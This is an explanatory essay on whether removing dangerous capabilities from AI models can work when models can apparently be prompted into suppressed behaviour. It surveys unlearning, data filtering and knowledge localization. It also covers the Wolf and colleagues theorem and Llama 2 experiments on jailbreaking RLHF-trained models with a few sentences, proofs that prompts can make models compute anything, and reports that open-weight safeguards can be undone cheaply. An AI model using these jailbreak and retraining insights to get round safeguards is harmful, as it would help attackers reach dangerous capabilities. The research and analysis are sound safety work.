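# Can removing dangerous capabilities make an AI model safe if any model can be prompted to do anything?

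## What capability removal is and what the argument says against it

Capability removal is the attempt to build an AI model that cannot do some dangerous thing, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. It goes further than the usual safeguard of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI attempted this in October 2026 by removing cyber-related data from the training material for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, while trying to keep general coding skill. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, which was lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the measures but higher than its predecessor's score.

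A common argument holds that removing dangerous capabilities from an AI model is bound to fail because a clever enough prompt can bring any behaviour back, and any training harsh enough to prevent this also ruins the model for legitimate uses. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different things, so we need to define some terms before judging the argument.

### How a language model gets its abilities

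A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on its *weights*, also called parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, or around three trillion in Kimi's case. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

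The weights get most of their content from *pretraining*. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) explains that developers sample passages from an enormous collection of text, have the model predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model continues almost any text plausibly. Continuing a chemistry paper plausibly requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the model gains abilities that no one specifically asked for. At this stage, it has no particular tendency to refuse anything.

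A *prompt* is the text a model receives when someone uses it, made up of the user's words and any instructions the developer puts before them. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can show the model how to do a task. For example, a model given a few English sentences with their French translations will translate the next one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the prompt does.

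*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text-predictor into an assistant. One common form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a separate network learns from these comparisons to score responses the way people would. The developer then adjusts the model's weights so that its responses score higher. According to Millière, this narrows the model's responses to sensitive prompts until nearly all the probability is on a small range of acceptable answers, which is why polite refusals use stock phrases.

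### Refusal, suppression and absence

Three models might each fail to answer a dangerous question about chemistry for a different reason. The first refuses because its training has tied refusal to requests that look like this one, so it may well answer a request that looks different. A prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse is called a *jailbreak*. The second gives a vague or wrong answer because further training has made the right one improbable, though the knowledge is still in its weights. The third gives the same wrong answer because the knowledge isn't in its weights. To answer correctly, it would have to learn the chemistry or find it in the prompt.

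*Suppression* is any training that makes a model less likely to show an ability but may leave the ability in place. Refusal is its visible form. *Removal* is a change after which the ability is no longer in the weights. People confuse the two mainly because suppression and ignorance can produce identical wrong answers. The word *capability* adds to the confusion because it means something a model can do under at least some realistic conditions, whether or not it normally does it. A model that routinely refuses may therefore have lost no capability.

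*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat control over capabilities as a separate goal from alignment with human values, and it places the common methods on this scale. RLHF and refusal training at best suppress a capability. The same is true of methods that steer a model's internal activity while it runs, because they leave the weights unchanged. The paper also points out that current benchmarks often miss abilities that a jailbreak or some fine-tuning would bring back. Certifying that a capability is absent remains an open problem, since a test can only show that it did not appear.

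### Three ways to aim at absence

*Unlearning* starts from a model that has already been trained. The developer assembles a "forget set" of material the model should lose and a "retain set" of material it should keep, then fine-tunes or edits the weights to worsen performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. This takes much less compute than training a new model, and it can work from just a sample of the unwanted material. However, several experiments suggest that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it.

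*Data filtering* acts earlier, by leaving chosen material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and found the resulting models much harder to retrain than models with other safeguards. But as Siddiqui and colleagues note, the developer has to find almost every document that contributes to the ability, and nobody yet has a reliable method for tracing an ability to those documents. If the ability turns up anyway, the developer has to train again on a smaller collection, which is very expensive.

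The newest approach, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls knowledge localization, trains the model on everything but steers what it learns about the dangerous subject into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this method has the practical advantage that it can yield two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it for everybody else.

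### What an attacker can reach

How much a safeguard has to withstand depends on what the attacker can access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy essay from a company that publishes open-weight models, describes the levels of access as stages of release.

At the most restricted level of access, an attacker can only send prompts to a model on the company's servers. The company can screen prompts and outputs, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A fine-tuning service also lets customers influence the model's weights by supplying examples for the provider to train it on. The training runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can still see what happens and cut a customer off. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, concedes that it allows worse misuse than prompting alone but considers it less risky than publishing the weights.

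Once a developer publishes a model, an attacker can delete the screening software, fine-tune the model without being monitored, and keep the files permanently. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the filtering experiments, concludes in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that suppression is plausible only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, is slightly more cautious, reporting that attackers can often remove developers' protections with little effort, but that the effort required varies and is not always clear.

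Anyone who holds the weights can also send prompts, so an argument that prompting alone defeats every safeguard would apply to all three levels, including the one where developers have the most control.

### The argument

Set out in steps, it runs:

1. For any model and any behaviour, some prompt will bring the behaviour out.
2. Suppression strong enough to matter also takes away the useful ability.
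3. Therefore the developer ends up with a worse tool that is no safer.

Taken literally, the argument's premises are in tension. If prompting can bring out any behaviour, it can bring out the useful behaviour too, and honest users lose little but convenience. The argument is stronger as a dilemma. Either the training is too light to destroy the dangerous ability, and a prompt recovers it, or the training is heavy enough to destroy the ability and destroys related useful abilities as well. The premise that any model can be prompted to do anything then has to hold only for models that still have the ability. This weakens the conclusion, because a heavily trained model is safer, even though it is no longer useful for the job.

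The opening premise itself has at least three readings, and they are not interchangeable.

On the *elicitation* reading, for any behaviour the model still has, some prompt will draw it out. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, within its own mathematical framework, that prompts can turn a small probability of a behaviour into a large one if training has weakened the behaviour without removing it. If the result carries over to real models, suppressing a dangerous behaviour will not reliably prevent it. The result does not apply to a model that has lost the ability altogether.

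The *computation* reading is that, for any program, some prompt will make the model carry it out. An ordinary computer can likewise run any chess program even if it contains none. A proof would have to show that the network can read instructions from its input and execute them step by step, and it would apply equally to a perfectly filtered model. But somebody has to write the program, so the attacker is supplying content the model lacks, whereas on the elicitation reading the attacker draws out what the model already holds.

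On the *text* reading, for any string of words, some prompt will make the model produce it. This is trivial if the prompt can contain the text, since a user can ask the model to repeat it. The claim is more interesting for prompts that do not contain the text, and a proof would have to show that such a prompt exists for every possible output. Even then, someone searching for the prompt that produces a particular document would ordinarily need to have the document already to know they had found the right prompt.

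A model that holds no dangerous facts can still be dangerous when an attacker supplies them. Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of the filtering experiments, used to lean towards thinking otherwise. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) recalls arguing in 2025 that a model adds little for an attacker who already has the relevant documents or a search tool. By autumn 2026 that argument looked wrong to O'Brien, who can write code but still gains enormously from AI agents that write it. An attacker may likewise have the papers but lack the skill or time to use them. How dangerous the model is in such cases depends on how well it reasons about unfamiliar material.

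The premise about lost usefulness also combines two claims. The first is that useful and dangerous work can depend on the same knowledge, which makes it hard to decide what to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need and which could also help someone make a pathogen. The second is that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from harmless pieces, and the only sure way to prevent that would be to make it worse at reasoning in general. This would be a problem even if exactly the right knowledge were removed, and it should grow as models improve.

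### Three positions

People who think suppression is futile see the weakness as part of what makes language models useful. Millière argues that in-context learning works rather like temporary fine-tuning, so a prompt can undo the developer's fine-tuning, and longer prompts give an attacker more room to do it. On this account, it is very hard to restrain a model that follows arbitrary instructions well without making it worse at following instructions. This argument covers RLHF and developers' standing instructions, but it does not address models that never learned the dangerous material. For those models, people who think suppression is futile argue that general skills carry over to dangerous uses. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, in the If Anyone Builds It online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superintelligent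 AI, discusses superhuman persuasion and compares a broadly capable system to one trained to drive red cars, which should be expected to drive blue ones too. The comparison is convincing for broad skills like persuasion, but much less so for the details of a laboratory protocol.

Defenders of true removal rely on that difference. Some dangerous abilities depend on specialised facts that are hard for a model to work out by reasoning if it did not see them in training. When O'Brien announced the filtering experiments in 2025, the idea was that even a fully jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it doesn't know the subject. No one in this camp claims that every ability can be removed cleanly. Thinking Machines limits its hopes to dangerous capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", calls the matter an open research question, and accepts that general reasoning may rebuild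 what a filter took out. O'Brien now says that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. On this view, such models would have to be unable to learn the material or reason about it at all, and nobody yet knows how to build that in.

The remaining position is that some attackers will get past any safeguard, but removal can still make a model safer by making this harder. Siddiqui and colleagues grant that removal may never hold against someone with unlimited resources, the weights and the training data. Most attackers have none of these in full, and a safeguard that demands expertise, time or money will stop many of them, particularly when developers combine several imperfect safeguards. On this view, both premises can be true without "no safer" following from them. How much safety removal adds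 then depends on how hard it is to get around. For open-weight models, undoing it can be cheap (Maiwald and colleagues put the computing bill for undoing the filtering of their largest protein model at about 80 dollars), and one person can do it and share the result with everyone. An attacker who has only prompts must find one that works before the company notices. To settle whether they can, a proof that such a prompt exists must also show how long the prompt has to be and how hard it is to find.

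## The theorem that a suppressed behaviour can be prompted back

The best-known proof about how long such a prompt has to be comes from Wolf and colleagues, who published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their theorem covers behaviours that training has made rare but not removed. The paper includes a formula for the number of sentences an attacker needs, which is about three for plausible values. The proof is simple, and the dispute is over its main assumption, that a model's bad behaviour comes from a distinct component that stays bad whatever text comes before it.

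### The two components

In Wolf and colleagues' framework, *Behavior Expectation Bounds*, a function B scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a given kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model can reply to the same prompt in different ways, so the framework uses the average score of the sentences the model might produce next. Without a prompt, a well-trained model has an average close to +1. The attacker wants a prompt that lowers the average to some bad value γ (gamma), which can be as low as −1.

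The framework then treats the model as a mixture of two smaller ones:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the whole model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is the probability under a badly behaved component, and P₊ is the probability under a well-behaved one. α (alpha) is the bad component's share before any prompt, which safety training makes small.

A model learns from many sources, some of them toxic, and one can think of its output as a blend of the kinds of text those sources contain. Grouping the worse sources together and the better ones together gives two components. Any model can be split this way mathematically, but the theorem requires a split that also meets two conditions.

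One condition is that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. Its average score must stay at or below γ whatever text comes first, including a polite conversation or a string of refusals.

The other is that the two components remain easy to tell apart. Suppose P₋ generates a text one sentence at a time. Each new sentence has one probability under P₋ and another under P₊. Wolf and colleagues average the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second over the sentences P₋ might generate. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If it stays above some number β (beta) however long the text gets, the components are *β-distinguishable*. When β is 10, a typical sentence from the bad component is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under that component as under the good one.

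### Why a few sentences are enough

If both conditions hold, Theorem 1 guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε (epsilon) is any margin the attacker likes. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which a detective could use to decide which of two suspects wrote a letter. The detective starts with some odds and, after each sentence, multiplies them by how many times more likely one suspect was to write it than the other. In the mixture, the odds of the bad component against the good one after a prompt s are likewise α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s).

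If the prompt is text that P₋ would write, each sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio, so a text of k sentences adds more than kβ on average. At least one text must do as well as the average, and that text raises the odds by a factor of at least e^(kβ). Once the odds strongly favour P₋, the whole model's next sentence is almost exactly what P₋ would write, and P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, including this one. The formula gives the prompt length at which the remaining difference between the model and P₋ is smaller than ε.

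Suppose log 1/α is 20, so the bad component's initial share is about two in a billion. If β is 10 and ε is 0.01, the result is (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.6 sentences. The table shows the odds if each sentence supplies exactly β.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad to good | Share of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 485 million | 0.0000002% |
| 1 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
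| 3 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

Further suppression does little to lengthen the prompt needed, because α enters the formula only through its logarithm. If the developer trains the model until the bad component is a thousand times rarer, the prompt grows by only about 0.7 of a sentence. To double the prompt's length, the developer would have to make the component about 200 billion times rarer.

The guarantee would matter less if working prompts were extremely rare. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ will work as prompts, provided the evidence in them doesn't vary too much around its average. With the values they later measured for one behaviour, at least nine in ten such texts would work once they were longer than five sentences. An attacker still needs a source of such text, since nobody can extract P₋ by inspecting a model.

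The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes. One sentence is enough for an insult, but a laboratory protocol takes pages. Wolf and colleagues note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, but α and β would then have different values, which they did not measure.

### System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers also use protections other than training, so the paper extends the theorem to some common ones. Each protection forces the attacker to use a longer prompt, but the longer prompt still works.

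A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer puts before the user's text. In the framework, good instructions are evidence for the good component, P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh them, so the length of the attacker's prompt grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Going by the paper's estimates, each sentence of instructions adds roughly 1.5 to 3 sentences to the guaranteed length, plus some smaller terms. This result needs extra assumptions, including that the good component is always less likely than the bad one to produce a bad sentence.

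In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it reads next. If a user opens by asking for a racist statement, the model will probably refuse, and that refusal counts as evidence for the good component. The user then has to write enough to outweigh all such replies. Repeating a short request many times may therefore never work, but a user who writes enough in each turn will still succeed.

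The remaining protection is best-of-n sampling, where the developer has the model write n answers and shows the user only the one with the best score. A bad answer gets through only if all n are bad. This adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt needed to produce a bad answer. With β at 10, choosing the best of a thousand answers adds 0.7 of a sentence, the same as making the bad component a thousand times rarer.

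All these lengths are upper limits on what the attacker needs, and shorter prompts may work.

### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta that had been through RLHF. Because they couldn't extract P₋ from the model, they made stand-ins for it by fine-tuning copies of the model on statements that showed a bad version of a trait, mainly agreeableness or hostility to immigration.

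They first estimated how distinguishable the components were, using the ordinary chat model as P₊. β was about 20 for agreeableness and roughly half that for hostility to immigration. Wolf and colleagues suggest possible values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for log 1/α, and the example above uses numbers within both ranges.

They then gave the chat model longer and longer texts from a stand-in. The difference between the two models' outputs shrank towards zero, and from the rate of decrease, they predicted that the chat model would switch after about three sentences. To check this, they collected 32 replies after each sentence of ten texts and sorted them by hand into good and bad. The share of good replies fell along the S-shaped curve the theory predicts, at about the predicted length. Meta's default system prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence.

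This result is a success for the theory, since an RLHF-trained model did show the suppressed behaviour after a few sentences, but it isn't a direct test of the mixture assumption. The fine-tuned copy is a different model from the original, so the original's drift towards the copy's behaviour doesn't prove that the original contained it. Making the copy also required access to the weights, which an attacker limited to prompts does not have.

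According to the appendices, the experiments used two kinds of stand-in, trained on the same statements in different formats. Text from one kind made the chat model behave badly, but text from the other left it well behaved, which is why Wolf and colleagues could use the chat model as P₊ when they estimated β. This is awkward for the theory, though the theory can accommodate it, because formatting is part of the text and can itself be evidence for one component or the other. But it means that α and β depend on more than the behaviour in question, and that a text full of bad behaviour won't necessarily make the model behave badly.

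Wolf and colleagues also ran the experiment on the version of Llama 2 13B that had only been pretrained. It started giving bad replies after a single sentence, when the chat model was still giving only good ones, but its estimated β was about five times smaller than the chat model's. They therefore conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β, making bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right text.

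If the conjecture is right, it could matter a lot, because β divides everything else in the formula. If a bad component starts with a share of one in a hundred, ε is 0.01, and training raises β fivefold, training would also have to push the share below one in a hundred billion billion to stop the guaranteed prompt from getting shorter. But in these experiments the chat model took longer to prompt into bad behaviour than the pretrained one, so RLHF gave net protection. The comparison of β is also shaky, since the two models received text in different formats. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open.

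### Whether later models fit the theory

Llama 2 is an old model, and the experiments covered only two traits in detail. Other researchers have since tested the underlying idea that a model treats its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is in.

The closest test of the claim about α is *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024). They worked out how quickly an ideal Bayesian learner should learn a task from examples in its prompt, then fitted the resulting curve to real models. The curve has separate terms for how probable a task is before any examples and for what the model knows about the task, so it can show which of the two changes with training.

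They began with small models trained on artificial text from five known sources. Fine-tuning on one source alone could sharply raise that source's initial share while leaving the models' knowledge of the others mostly intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppressed sources stopped coming back. Training that rewards the model for preferring one output over another did change the models' knowledge, but it also damaged their knowledge of the source it was supposed to favour.

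They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's safety and instruction training. The training lowered the initial share of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour came back when the prompt contained enough examples. This supports the part of the conjecture about α. It doesn't particularly support the part about β, because the training changed how probable the unsafe behaviour was at the start, not how well the model could pick it up from examples.

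Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, got even closer agreement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of questions answered in the style of a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same style. As examples were added, this likelihood followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising suddenly. A model of accumulating evidence predicted results it had not been fitted to with a correlation of 0.98. But they had chosen personas that they expected Llama to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the result shows how prompting brings out a behaviour when it succeeds, not that it will succeed for every behaviour.

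Their results also differ from the simplest version of the theorem. Each new example added less evidence than the one before, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that every sentence adds at least β. Wolf and colleagues anticipated this in an appendix. The evidence per sentence can shrink as the prompt grows, and as long as the total still grows without limit, a prompt still exists, though it has to be longer. If the total grew with the square root of the number of sentences, for instance, the example above would need about 7 sentences instead of 2.6, and making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add about 4 sentences instead of 0.7. If the total approached a ceiling, the guarantee would fail for any component rare enough.

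Wolf and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, might fix the weakness, because their theorem assumes that the developer leaves the model alone after training. But Bigelow and colleagues found that steering acts like a change in the initial odds, and that its effect simply adds to the prompt's. If this holds generally, steering of a fixed strength makes the attacker write a longer prompt but doesn't stop the attack.

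None of this proves that language models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues say they don't claim it, because on seven real models some curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as theirs. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that the hypothesis is false. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster has seen fifty coin flips and imagines some more, based on its own predictions. The imagined flips contain no new information, so they shouldn't change its forecasts on average. In tests on simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this requirement in some settings, especially when they generated long sequences.

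Falck and colleagues tested whether models treat a series of examples as interchangeable draws from a single source, which the theorem's proof doesn't require. Any model that assigns probabilities to whole texts obeys Bayes' rule when someone splits it into components, because of how conditional probability works. Their result is therefore a better reason to distrust precise forecasts of prompt length than to distrust the theorem. Whether the theorem applies depends on the bad component.

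### What the mixture assumption leaves out

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah at first thought the theorem was false. His counterexample was a model that can produce only three sentences, A, B and C, of which only C is bad. The model produces C 20% of the time with no prompt, but never after any prompt. No prompt can therefore make bad behaviour more common in this model, even though it is quite common without one.

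Shah withdrew the counterexample after a reply pointed out a misreading. The paper requires P₋ to behave badly after every prompt, but Shah had taken it to require this after at least one prompt. The three-sentence model has no such component, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The example still refutes the popular version of the result, that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be prompted back.

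Shah remained unimpressed. If bad behaviour is possible after every prompt, and an attacker can always add more evidence for it, it is not surprising that the attacker can make it likely. The discussion that followed made the objection more precise by showing that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. Without that assumption, a model could ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence some fixed fraction of the time. Bad behaviour would always be possible, and the bad sentences could be as different from the good ones as we like, but no prompt of any length would have any effect.

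The model that ignores its prompt doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose the bad component writes only bad sentences. Since it makes up a share α of the whole model, the unprompted model must have a probability of at least α of writing any given number of bad sentences in a row. If the model that ignores its prompt writes a bad sentence one time in a thousand, its chance of writing ten in a row is one in 10³⁰, and longer runs are even less likely, so the chance eventually falls below any fixed α above zero. The theorem therefore requires some chance that the model starts out bad and stays bad indefinitely, which is a much stronger condition than writing an occasional bad sentence.

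Real models don't ignore their prompts, and in the experiments above they respond to text roughly as the theory predicts. A more realistic worry is that a model might disregard part of a prompt or change character halfway through, as a chat model does when it reads several offensive sentences and then declines to continue. Such a model may not contain a component that is bad after every prompt, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

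But that doesn't make the model safe. Suppose that whenever it is in its bad state, it has a 5% chance of returning to its good state before the next sentence. It then fails the theorem's condition, because a run of bad sentences becomes less likely the longer it gets. But a prompt that puts it firmly in the bad state will still get a bad sentence 95% of the time, which is nearly as useful as a guarantee to an attacker who can try again. So the objection refutes the claim that prompting must always work, but it does much less to show that suppression is reliable in practice.

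### Why removal is a possible escape

The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability, and this difference from its popular version matters most for removal. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a "finite probability", and in their slides, Wolf and colleagues conclude that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". Read literally, these statements would rule out removal as well, because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Every possible text therefore has some tiny probability, including a correct weapon design that appeared nowhere in the training data.

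The theorem applies only if the model has a component that reliably produces the behaviour, and a model can give a text a non-zero probability without having one. A model that knows no chemistry could in principle write a correct synthesis by luck, but it has no component that tends to do so, so a prompt has nothing to strengthen. An attacker might get it to write in the style of a chemistry manual, but the contents would be wrong.

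Most safety training, by contrast, only changes the odds of outputs the model could already produce, so it can make an output very unlikely but not impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls such training "support-preserving". In the theorem's terms, it lowers α but leaves P₋ unchanged. Removing a capability would require eliminating P₋, or at least the knowledge that makes its output dangerous.

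A rival theorem also leaves open whether removal would work. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) treat language models as producing longer passages instead of single sentences, and they divide a prompt into a topic and a way of asking about it. The attacker can change only the way of asking. They prove that some jailbreak will exist under reasonable assumptions, one of which is that the model can still produce the harmful passages from pretraining after safety training. They support this assumption by citing experiments in which other researchers recovered such passages from safety-trained models. They also argue that a model that imitates its training text well will reproduce harmful material if the text contained it. Leaving that material out of the training text would undercut both this argument and the assumption that the passages survive safety training.

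Removal is much more plausible for some behaviours than for others. The traits in the Llama 2 experiments were attitudes, and a model needs no special knowledge to be disagreeable. Removing that ability would mean removing a good deal of ordinary English. Experiments support the theorem best for attitudes and personas, where removal is least realistic, and much less for specialised knowledge.

It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a developer has eliminated P₋ or only made it very rare. In the example above, the bad component started with a share of two in a billion. A developer who sampled a million texts from the unprompted model would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing it, even though a three-sentence prompt would bring it out. Clean results on ordinary tests are therefore almost no evidence that P₋ has been removed.

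An attacker who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt doesn't need P₋. To find out how much an attacker can do this way, we need proofs about what models can compute from instructions.

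## Proofs that some prompt makes a model compute anything

A computer is *universal* if it can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Proofs published since 2024 show that language models, including at least one that anyone can download, can be universal. This supports the computation reading of the argument's opening premise, and a developer can't avoid it by filtering the training data. But untrained networks turn out to be universal too, so universality is a very poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous.

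### What a universal machine does

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With the right table, a Turing machine can add numbers, sort a list or play chess. Computer scientists generally accept that whatever a mechanical procedure can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate too.

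A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. Its table of rules can be very small, and the one in the example below has 15 states and two symbols. None of the rules are specific to chess or addition, so all the knowledge of chess is in the description, and the machine can't play with a blank tape.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, can work in the same way. They chose the transformer's weights by hand and showed that, for every computable function, some prompt makes this one transformer compute it. The prompt contains a program made of simple instructions, such as moving along one of two tapes, writing a 0 or a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current square holds a 1. The transformer runs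 the program by writing down each step, and it uses this record to keep track of the tapes.

The transformer can't have memorised all these functions, since there are infinitely many and its size is finite. The prompt can't list the answers either, because a finite prompt has to work for an unlimited number of inputs. But the proof assumes that the network does its arithmetic exactly, and nobody trained this transformer. The proof therefore leaves open whether the models people use have the same property.

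### The rulebook in Llama 4's prompt

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that a version of Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, can be prompted to compute anything. The proof uses a *Lag system*, a set of rules for rewriting a string of symbols. Each step applies the rule for the string's first two symbols, which adds one or two symbols to the end, and then deletes the first symbol. If the rules include "AB gives C" and "BC gives A", the string ABC becomes BCC, and then CCA.

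This is close to what a language model does, since it also reads some text and adds to the end. Lewandowski and colleagues translated the universal machine with 15 states into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. They then ran an automated search for a system prompt that would make Llama 4 apply every rule correctly. The search tried one prompt after another, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until one worked for all 1,857.

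They also set the model to always choose the most probable token, so if it applies a rule correctly once, it will do so every time. Every step of any computation uses one of these rules, so a model that gets all of them right can carry out any computation, however long. Anyone with the weights can check every rule, which makes the result unusually solid for a claim about a trained model.

The system prompt contains all the rules. In each step, Llama 4 receives these rules and two symbols, and must give the matching output. It doesn't have to work out the rules or understand the program it is running.

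The proof also needs *extended decoding*, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and some computations need more memory than any fixed limit allows. In extended decoding, the full string is stored outside the model, and a simple loop gives the model the next two symbols from the front and adds its output to the back. Each step deletes only one symbol, but some rules add two, so the string can grow forever. The universal computer is the model together with the loop and unlimited storage. This isn't a serious objection to the proof, since a laptop is also universal only if we assume unlimited storage, but the setup is very different from typing a question into a chat window.

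Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that some prompt exists for any computable behaviour, so a model's failure to produce one is in principle "a failure of prompt engineering". On this view, if a filtered model can't design a weapon, the user hasn't found the right prompt. Such a prompt does exist, provided that a program for designing the weapon exists. But anyone who could write that program could also run it on an ordinary computer, much faster and with nobody watching, so the proof doesn't give an attacker any new capability.

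### Universality without training

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which can't follow instructions in English because they haven't been trained on any text. In place of a system prompt, they trained a *codebook* consisting of two small networks. One turns each of the 249 symbols into numbers that the random network takes as input, and the other turns the random network's output back into symbols. They adjusted the codebook until the random network gave the right output for all 1,857 rules, without changing the random network itself. They repeated this with 30 random initialisations and three kinds of network, and every run succeeded once the networks were large enough.

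They conclude that training gives a language model what they call *programmability*, rather than its power to compute. Programmability means that people can easily find a suitable prompt, often by just asking for what they want in English.

The result seems to depend largely on the codebook, which Lewandowski and colleagues fitted to the full list of rules. That makes it less worrying for safety. A random network is the most thoroughly filtered model possible, since it has learned no chemistry, programming or language. It is still universal, but whatever made it follow these particular rules came from outside the network.

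Other proofs use *soft prompts*, which consist of arbitrary numerical vectors instead of words, so ordinary users can't type them. Earlier work, including *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), showed that soft prompts can make specially constructed transformers approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved a similar result for a network with a single attention layer and random weights. The result holds for every *Hölder* function, which is roughly a function with no sudden jumps.

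Suppose we want the network to give the altitude at any point on a map. We can estimate it by averaging the altitudes measured at other points, giving more weight to the nearest ones. *Attention*, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, is also a weighted average. Hsu and Lai work out soft prompt vectors that make the two averages almost identical. Each vector stores the location and altitude of one measurement. They prove that such vectors exist with probability 1 when the network's weights are random.

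The network does the averaging, but all the information about the landscape is in the prompt. A more accurate answer takes many more measurements. Reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many for a two-dimensional map without cliffs, and about a million times as many for an equally smooth function of ten variables, ignoring some slower-growing terms.

### Eliciting and supplying

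Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns eliciting behavior a model already has, since it requires a component that already behaves badly. In the universality proofs, the prompt supplies what the model lacks, so they work even for a network that has nothing to elicit. People who say that a model "can be prompted to do anything" often conflate these two kinds of result.

The simplest case of supplying is a lookup table. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, constructed a transformer that reads such a table from a single soft-prompt vector. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carl and Dina have drawn lots to decide who buys a present for whom. We number them from 1 to 4 in that order and write the result like this:

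| Giver | Recipient | Number in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (1) | Carl (3) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Ben (2) | Ann (1) | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Carl (3) | Dina (4) | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Dina (4) | Ben (2) | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The soft prompt is the vector (0.75, 0.25, 1.00, 0.50). If a user enters Carl's number, the transformer takes the third entry, multiplies it by four and outputs 4, which stands for Dina. There are 256 tables of this size, counting those in which people buy presents for themselves or several people buy for the same person. Each table has its own prompt, but the transformer's weights are the same for all of them.

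So some prompt makes the transformer output who is buying Carl's present. But you have to know the answer already to write that prompt. Someone who doesn't know it could try all 256 prompts, and they would get every possible answer without being able to tell which was right. The same is true of a dangerous fact that a model never learned and that nobody can work out from what it did learn.

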